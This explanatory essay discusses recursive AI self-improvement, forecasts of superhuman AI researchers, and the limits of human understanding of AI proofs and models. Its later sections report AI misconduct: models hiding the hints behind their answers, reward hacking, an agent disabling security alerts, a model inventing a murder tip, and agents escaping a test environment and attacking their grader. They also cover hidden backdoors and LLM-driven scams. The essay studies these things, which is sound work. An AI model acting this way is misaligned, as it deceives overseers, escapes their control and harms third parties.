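Of these requirements, improving the training is the easiest to meet, because AI systems already do it on a small scale. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training, and agents ran several rounds of training on a Nemotron model. People still chose the goals and the tests in both cases, so Bentley is right that neither system did research on its own, but this doesn't show that later systems will need the same help.

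His point about hardware is stronger, but better software can partly make up for a lack of new chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. If AI could achieve another 700-fold cut in one year, on chips companies already own, most people would call it an explosion. But human researchers made the first cut while their supply of chips was growing fast, so AI might not match it with a fixed supply.

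AI systems need more real-world testing for some skills than for others. An AI can check whether it has made a training program faster by running the program and timing it, but testing a new drug requires a laboratory and then patients. Bentley's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could quickly become better at everything, but a weaker reason to doubt a large speed-up in software research.

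The Chinese researchers behind the five-level scale accept part of the objection. According to Live Science, they wrote in their paper that self-improvement serves no purpose if developing and testing each successor costs more than the successor is worth.

### Does imitation stop at human level?

Another objection applies specifically to LLMs. The 2023 essay *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion) argues that a model trained to imitate people should level off at about human ability. For example, if a model learned chess only by predicting the moves of average players, then once it predicted them perfectly, playing better would make its predictions worse. Its training would therefore push it back towards average play, however much computing power it had.

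Such a ceiling wouldn't necessarily prevent a large acceleration, because a company could run very many copies of a model that matched a good researcher. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used an average of 500,000 tokens for about a day of human work. Dividing one number by the other gives

10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 20 million researchers.

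The real number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models. Twenty million copies would also interfere with each other's work, and might never produce an idea that takes a genius. Still, even two million copies would far outnumber the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

Developers no longer train LLMs only to imitate people. They also reward models for answers that pass a check, even if no person would have given them, so the training doesn't limit a model to the human level. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players this way, and in 2026 LLMs helped prove theorems that people had failed to prove for generations. LLMs can therefore exceed human ability in subjects with good automatic checks.

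Only some results in AI research can be checked quickly. Karpathy's *autoresearch* agent could test within minutes whether an edit had helped, but a company has no quick test for which research direction to pursue over the next two years. Outside computing, feedback is often slower, noisier or more expensive, and Chan and colleagues say it is still an open question how widely this kind of training will work.

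Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. In their model, the narrow abilities can run away while the broad ones don't, and they think this is the more likely outcome in the near term. Models would make rapid progress in mathematics and software, and slow progress in messier work. This gap might not last, because a system that is superhuman only at improving algorithms could discover a way to learn new skills from very few examples.

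There is some evidence that models are also getting better at judgment. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that models' judgment isn't limited to human level either, though choosing a project's next step is easier than choosing the project. In the Harvard Gazette, Jonathan Zittrain describes a further reply from people who think that even models with limited imagination have absorbed enough human ideas to build and test designs quite unlike their own.

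### The forecasts of late 2026

The boldest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about an intelligence explosion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. On November 10, 2026, they all thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

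Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which they read as showing that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that much acceleration by November a chance of under 4%. They then tried several ways of projecting the new data forward:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in models' research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
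| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing productivity gain per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, because most rely on recent figures from one company. METR also called its estimate of how much AI contributed to the speed-up substantially uncertain. If better training methods caused more of the speed-up than METR estimated, most of these dates would be later.

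The group has also changed its forecasts often. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. By the end of that year, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought things were going more slowly and named "around 2030", while the group's new model forecast superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. These forecasts concern different milestones, so they aren't exactly comparable. Changing a forecast when new data arrive is reasonable, but changes this large suggest the next report could move the dates by years again.

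In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reads the same evidence more cautiously. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people overreacted to METR's report because they had ignored what the companies were already saying. But he also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

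Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a longer timetable in May 2026. He saw a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that what can seem like a fanciful story "may instead be a real trend". The trend includes Claude writing a growing share of Anthropic's code and models finishing longer tasks.

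Clark's 60% is for a system building a successor without help, which could happen without a runaway. The work might still take as long as it would take a human team, or each generation might be harder to improve than the last. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. That would be closer to a runaway. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Their answers would probably be higher today, because they predate the evidence from 2026.

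Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that anyone who claims a firm timetable strikes him as "deluded or selling something". Clark's company was indeed preparing to sell shares, but the AI Futures Project wants companies to pause. Clark and the AI Futures Project also both gave probabilities rather than a fixed date. Zittrain noted that some of the most aggressive predictions about AI from 10 or 15 years ago have come true, so his doubt is as much a reason to distrust a confident forecast that it will take decades as a confident forecast of 2027.

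## Can people follow what such a system does?

Whenever an AI system becomes able to build its own successor, people may or may not be able to follow what it does. They already can't follow some of what today's models do. The phrase "beyond human understanding" covers four different situations, though. Suppose an AI agent proposes a change to the way a company trains its next model:

- The change runs to a million lines of code. An engineer could follow any page of it, but nobody has time to read it all.
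- A program proves that the new code gives the same results as the old code in half the time, but nobody can see why the trick works.
- The change alters a model's weights, and nobody can say what procedure the new weights carry out.
- The change passes every test and also does something that no test looked for.

More readers would help in the first case and do nothing for the last.

### More than anyone can read

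Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. That is almost three times as much code as a Boeing 787 needs to operate, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Reading it at ten seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year, would take 24 years.

Much of that was padding. Alpöge called his own code "full of garbage obviously", as Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports. His colleagues cut it to about 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks to read at the same pace. They also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines, according to Root.cz.

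Length is a poor guide to depth. Mathematicians have understood the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, but Claude's version in the proof language Lean came to 13 million lines, as Udinmwen reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026). The ratio of formal to human length is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). At 40 lines a page, it is about 2,500 here, presumably in part because the code has to spell out earlier results that the paper could cite.

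Many separate results are harder to compress. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, which its model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, had Claude build a web page to help him find his way around the ones in his field. In *Open No More* (2026), he expected that it would take a while to process them all.

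Companies whose models write most of their code have the same problem every day. Their engineers can find common faults by reading a sample of the code, but they will probably miss rare ones. If a million lines contain one harmful line, an engineer who reads 10,000 of them at random has a 1% chance of seeing it.

### A theorem with a certificate

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two calculations on a matrix, a square table of numbers. If the rows of a 2 × 2 matrix are a, b and c, d, then

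determinant = ad − bc, permanent = ad + bc.

A larger matrix has more products to add up, and a 13 × 13 matrix has more than six billion, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. A shortcut lets a computer find the determinant without listing every product. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, even though it differs from the determinant only in its signs.

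VP is roughly the class of formulas that a computer can work out with a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n⁵. The determinant belongs to it. VNP is a larger class, and the permanent is one of its hardest members, so the two classes differ exactly if the permanent is not in VP. Anthropic's model proved that an n × n permanent needs at least about

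2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

operations, where c is some positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the total eventually exceeds n⁵, n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. OpenAI's model got a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Both proofs come with a version in Lean. Trusting a Lean proof depends on the kernel, a small program that checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.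 These checks don't require trusting the model, because the kernel checks every proof the same way, whatever its source.

People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers a wrongly coded theorem a bigger problem than bugs in Lean. But confirming the theorem means reading its statement and the definitions it depends on, which is far less work than reading the roughly 73,000 lines of Anthropic's proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already reviewed a standard statement in the library mathlib, and the checkers began by comparing Alpöge's theorem with it.

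The certificate also doesn't cover the paper that accompanies the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a user who gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for a true statement and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof in which the faulty part had been replaced, with no note of the change. In another example, the user's argument was correct, but the model still wrote a different one. So a mathematician who studies the readable version of an AI proof may be studying an argument that the kernel never checked.

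### Following every step without seeing why

Someone can check every step of a proof and still not understand it. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours checking all of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. His adviser then stopped him from presenting the details and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

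Mathematicians are at an early stage of understanding the proof that VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic's documentation stated, "No human mathematician has checked the proof." A day after the release, Fortnow could describe the proof's outline in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The argument splits the problem into two cases, using a tool that Volker Strassen developed. It handles one case with linear algebra and the other with diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. The proof makes essentially no use of the elaborate geometric programme that other researchers had designed for this kind of problem, and Fortnow could not say what that means for the programme.

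Scott Aaronson, another leading complexity theorist, thought the two companies' proofs looked similar "from what little I understand so far". He suspected that there was an explanation for how they get around a known obstacle, but he couldn't give it yet. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that it might take years to understand the many solutions coming from the two companies, though he presumed them correct. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* says that researchers need time to study the proofs and see where else the methods apply. According to Root.cz, no full review by human mathematicians was known as of November 27.

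Earlier AI proofs suggest that people could follow such a system's work. OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis took up 49 pages, but a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante. *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (2026) is strong evidence of human understanding, because it replaces the most inscrutable step in a proof by OpenAI's Astra model with a clearer construction and then extends the method to get a better result.

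Other proofs have been harder to follow. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had made his work easier, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof even now, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao on the Riemann proof: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." Michael Rubinstein's 15-step account suggests that there was more to learn.

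Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto, distinguishes proofs that nobody has explained well from proofs too complicated to read in a lifetime, according to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. The half-page summary puts the quasi-Riemann proof in the first group, and so far nobody has shown that any of the famous AI proofs belongs in the second. Human authors usually leave traces of which steps matter and which approaches failed. AI proofs have mostly lacked this surrounding knowledge, which Tao calls the "penumbra" of a proof.

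People often don't need an intuition for why a self-improvement works. If a proof checker confirms that a faster program always gives the same output as the old one, a company can use it without knowing why it works. They need the intuition when they want to know where else a method will work, or when nobody can write down the property they want as a theorem.

### How much of a model can researchers explain?

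Unlike a Lean file, a trained model has no list of steps. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do." He was explaining why it is so hard to prove that no efficient program can solve certain problems. Such a proof would have to cover every possible setting of a network's weights.

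Researchers can explain particular answers. For example, Anthropic's team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. But the team reported in 2025 that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the method captured only a fraction of the computation. A person needed a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas a long agent task can involve hundreds of thousands of tokens.

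In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the missing part differently. They trained a second network to rewrite GPT-4's activations as combinations of 16 million features, many of which people could interpret. When they ran GPT-4 on the rewritten activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even a perfect rewriting would have given the researchers only a list of parts, not an explanation of how the parts work together.

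Both results are from older models, and the methods have probably improved since. But the models have also grown, and no one has published anything close to a full account of how a leading one works.

### Do models write down their real reasons?

A reasoning trace would be an easy way around this problem if it recorded how the model reached its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether it does in 2023, using two tricks. In one, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), then asked a new question. In the other, the user suggested an answer. Both tricks made the models choose the favoured answer more often. The user's suggestion had the larger effect, lowering GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such biased answers, and only one explanation mentioned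 what had biased the model.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which, unlike the earlier models, had learned to reason at length before answering. They asked each question twice, once with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very likely caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

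The same group then trained a model in six settings where a flaw in the scoring let it earn points for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of the problems, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This result is the most worrying for self-improvement, because people reading the traces would have seen plausible arguments for the answers while training was rewarding the model for exploiting the flaw.

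However, a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so these tests can understate how much the traces reveal. When METR used hints too complicated to follow without working through them in writing, the traces almost always revealed the hint. A trace is therefore better evidence about reasoning the model has to write out than about what tipped a close decision. Models' explanations of their own behaviour can be unreliable in other settings too. GPT-5, for instance, misdescribed the clues it had used to spot AI-written text.

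### A taste for owls

A change can also have an effect that nobody would think to test for. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in 2025 with what they called subliminal learning.

Researchers told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. It answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. Students trained on numbers from a copy that had not been told it loved owls showed no such change.

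In a more serious version, the teacher model had become malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. Neither people nor AI classifiers could find the trait in the training data.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student were different kinds of model, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a secret message about owls. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change Δ, and let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original ones by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same point and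 takes a small step towards those outputs changes its own weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The formula covers only one small step and doesn't specify how much of a trait is passed on. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect is fragile. It depends on a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. But developers who don't know a trait is being passed on can't count on suppressing it by accident.

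Self-improvement often creates conditions in which one model can pass an unwanted trait to another. In a method such as STaR, a model produces training text, and software uses that text to train a copy with the same starting weights. The copy could pick up such a trait even if a checker confirms that every answer in the text is right.

Testing the finished student is the natural defence, and it works for traits that are common and that someone thinks to look for. It is weaker for rare ones. If a model does something harmful in 3 of every 10,000 uses, the chance that 10,000 random tests all come out clean is

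0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be reasonably confident that it fails less than 0.03% of the time. At a billion uses a day, that could still mean up to 300,000 failures a day. Tests are even less useful against deliberate concealment. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no efficient test of its answers will find. Outside reviewers have also found gaps in how AI companies monitor their own agents.

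### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't forbid

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property. This holds for any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, provided that some programs have it and others don't. People sometimes take the theorem to mean that nobody could ever verify a self-improving system.

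No tool can always detect whether a program will ever print "yes". If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P ever finishes, by testing a new program that runs P silently and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no tool can determine whether P finishes for every P.

The theorem concerns a single method that works for *every* program, so people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "no" will clearly never print "yes". In 2009, a group in Australia finished a proof that the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks with 300 hidden neurons, which were designed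 to prevent collisions between aircraft.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a model with a fixed context window and no outside memory, because such a model can receive only finitely many prompts. Someone could in principle test them all, but there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is far too many to try. Models with unlimited external memory can run any program, so the theorem applies to them as a class. But developers can choose which of these models to build. They could accept only changes that come with a proof of safety, and reject the rest without deciding whether they are safe.

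Deciding what to prove is the harder problem. The seL4 specification covers rules such as which program may read which part of memory. Nobody has a formula for "gives honest advice" or "has no preference for owls", so a checker cannot verify either property.

### Trusting a stronger chess player

People often rely on things they can't predict in detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used chess to make this point. A spectator can be confident that a grandmaster will beat an amateur without being able to predict a single move. A spectator who could predict every move would play as well as the grandmaster.

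Chess ratings even put a number on this confidence. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics. It uses only the results of earlier games.

People can sometimes foresee a system's results even when they can't follow its moves. If a model has designed faster training code a hundred times and the code has always worked, people can reasonably expect the next piece to work too.

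This kind of trust depends on knowing what the player is trying to do. Everyone knows that a grandmaster wants to win, and the rules decide who has won, but people infer an AI system's goal from its training and past behaviour. The model that exploited flawed scoring on 99% of problems was very good at reaching a goal, but not the one its developers intended. A strong record on one task is also weak evidence about a different task, and a system that redesigns its successor may change the task.

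### Could explanations keep up?

People may get better at following these systems than the discussion so far assumes, because the systems can help them. Fortnow asked Claude for a better account of one of OpenAI's October proofs and got one, and he suggests asking AI for help whenever a proof becomes hard to follow. Head Topics reports that Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects AI to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. Claude also helped make the Riemann proof, which a model had produced, more readable by shortening it.

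Theory gives some support to this hope, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. People can even check a claim about something they cannot perceive. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls behind their back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A friend who sees a difference will always be right, but one who is bluffing has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the colour-blind person excellent evidence of a difference they cannot see. Computer scientists have proved that similar exchanges allow a weak checker to verify a strong prover's answers to problems far too hard for the checker to solve.

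AI can help with interpretability too. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what each neuron in the older model GPT-2 responds to. To test a description, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activity on other text, so nobody had to take the description on trust. But only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that predicted their activity well, even though GPT-4 is far stronger than GPT-2. To follow a self-improving system, people would often need an older model they trust to explain a newer, stronger one.

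AI assistance will probably work better where people can test the explanations. In mathematics, an expert can compare a half-page summary with the proof. People can partly test an explanation of a model's internals by changing an activation and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted. An explanation of why a new training recipe is a good idea is much harder to test, and the assistant may be no more candid about its reasons than the models in the hint experiments were. If the assistant shares its starting weights with the system it is checking, it may also have picked up the same traits.

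Gasarch predicts that people will eventually understand the AI proofs, fix them if necessary, and write enlightening versions, but that each of these steps will take time. OpenAI published nine more papers on November 24, one day after its proof of VP ≠ VNP. Mathematicians can study those at their own pace, because a theorem stays true while they work through it. A company that uses each model to help build the next would have to pause development to let people catch up, and its competitors might not pause.

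## Is a system that lacks understanding less dangerous?

People who think that LLMs only predict text often conclude that they can't do much harm. Many people who fear AI accept the same link between understanding and danger. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that the alarmed often talk about machine consciousness and what AI systems want, and that critics then use this language to dismiss the alarm. The sceptic's argument goes like this:

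1. LLMs don't understand what they write or do.
2. A system that doesn't understand what it does can't do great harm.
3. So LLMs can't do great harm.

The second premise is false as it stands. The smallpox virus understands nothing, yet it killed about 300 million people in the 20th century. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread by itself through company networks around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such abilities "competence without comprehension". His example was termites, which build elaborate mounds although no termite knows the plan. The Breakthrough essay is skeptical of talk of conscious AI, but says that software doesn't have to be self-aware "to do terrible damage".

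Searle's argument doesn't support the premise either, because a Chinese Room that answers as well as a native speaker would also give good advice on how to rob a bank.

### What a lack of understanding might prevent

Sceptics can argue more convincingly that smallpox and NotPetya each did one thing and could not make a new plan when people fought back. To do lasting harm against opposition, a system would have to keep a plan going through situations nobody foresaw, and a system with shallow knowledge should fail at that. For example, the model trained on taxi journeys did much worse on detours, and the research agents that Salvaggio describes stuck with approaches that were plainly failing.

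This version makes a prediction about what LLMs can do, so results can refute it. It also protects people from some harms much better than from others, because the cost of failure varies. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and each failure carries a probability q that someone notices and stops it for good. If it can otherwise keep trying, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

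0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99q).

For an attack on a well-guarded power station, q might be 20%, which gives the agent about a 5% chance of success. For a scam message that most people delete, q might be 0.1%, which raises the chance to 91%. An unreliable system is therefore unlikely to carry out a plan that must work within the first few tries, but it can still do a lot of harm by making many attempts when failure has little consequence.

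### Harm by mistake

A third position disagrees with the sceptic and holds that a capable system may be dangerous because it doesn't understand what it is doing, which means nobody can predict where it will go wrong. This danger depends on capability, since a system that can't break into computers won't break into the wrong one by mistake.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from 2026 in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

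In the earliest case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the system it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. It tried eight times to quit but couldn't, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. It then found an outside organisation's machine, mistook it for part of the exercise, broke in and viewed one person's private information. It considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party in only 1% of the passages in its reasoning.

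A person told the exercise was sealed off might have made the same mistake at first, so the case is weak evidence that the model lacked understanding. It is better evidence that a false belief is more dangerous in a system that is good at breaking into computers.

Other mistakes were odder. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It took this to include security notifications and disabled them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to demonstrate how to interact with web pages. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that the model came across a page about an unsolved murder, made up a tip and sent it in. The tip went to a spam folder and never reached the investigators.

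These errors did little damage, and none of them required a hostile goal. They are hard to prevent because few people would think to test for them. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't test a model in every situation, and that behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. In one of its studies, some models often reasoned about what a test was meant to check. Those models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is good news but also means that the tests didn't accurately predict their behaviour.

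The best-known incident looks less like a misunderstanding. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). The agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, tried to compromise the system grading them, and communicated with each other when they should have been isolated. Jonathan Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that such communication can change how systems behave in ways that testing a single model won't easily reveal.

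The Breakthrough essay argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI had then given the agents impossible tasks and switched off its usual safeguards. This explanation may well be right, and it suggests that better training and security would help, but an ordinary cause doesn't make an attack less harmful. The essay also says that every high-profile incident involved models in training or tests, but OpenAI's agent disabled the security alerts while doing real work inside the company.

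### Counterfeit people

When a machine passes for a person, the harm depends on what the victim believes, not on whether the machine understands anything. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, Dennett called such machines "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money. Whoever accepts a forged banknote loses money, and enough forgeries make people distrust real money too. He feared people would lose trust in conversation in the same way, and he wanted heavy penalties for both making counterfeit people and passing them on.

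Benjamin Bergen, whose experiments with Jones showed that LLMs can win Turing's game, told UC San Diego that plenty of people would like to use bots to get someone's social security number, vote or money. Jones said that the game is "about lying for the models" and that they seem to be very good at it.

Researchers have measured some of these harms. In a romance scam, a criminal spends weeks winning someone's trust before asking for money. Gilad Gressel and colleagues (2025) had volunteers exchange messages for a week with human operators and with an LLM agent, without revealing that one partner was a machine. The volunteers trusted the LLM more, and 46% complied with its harmless request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The study was small, but it lasted far longer than any Turing test with similar results. The researchers also interviewed people who had worked in the scam industry,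 and estimated that 87% of the labour is routine conversation that an LLM could take over.

Also in 2025, the news agency Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding sent 108 older volunteers scam emails that chatbots had written. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link. The test didn't include emails written by people, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots' emails were more effective.

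In another experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than a thousand LLM-written comments, without the participants' consent, in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the LLM changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, and that no user had said they suspected a machine was writing. The researchers dropped their plan to publish after the forum's moderators exposed the experiment in April 2025, so the figures never went through normal review.

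Chatbots can persuade people without pretending to be human. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters talk to chatbots that argued for a candidate, and told the voters that they were talking to an AI. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Dennett's proposals would help against fraud, which depends on deceiving the victim, but much less against this kind of influence.

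Even if LLMs fail in unfamiliar situations, as the sceptic argues, that gives people little protection from manipulation. Small talk, flattery and political arguments are among the most common things in a model's training text, and scammers lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. But nobody knows how much extra fraud LLMs have caused, partly because victims often can't tell who or what wrote to them.

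### Losing control of AI development

The main fear about self-improvement is that people will lose control of it. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". His main reason is that AI works much faster than people, so development gets faster as AI does more of it.

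People could lose control this way even if the AI understood nothing and wanted nothing. A company might hand over decisions because AI makes them faster, check a smaller share of them each month, and let a flaw that no test catches carry over into the next model. Unlike an attacker, the system would face no opposition unless its developers later tried to stop it. Until then, they would restart its failed experiments and buy it more chips. Zittrain thinks there might be ways to reverse course, but that people might not want to use them because they would lose the advances that cheap superintelligence brings.

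The sceptic can reply that agents with poor judgment would get stuck long before this happened. That is reassuring only if their judgment stays poor, and companies are working hard to improve it.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026), he did so partly because he worried that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He was also worried by the Hugging Face incident, and feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

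Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. Leading companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states and might set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reports that he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety research. The second step may require the US government to waive antitrust rules, and the third depends on rivals such as China slowing down too.

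### Do the warnings serve the companies?

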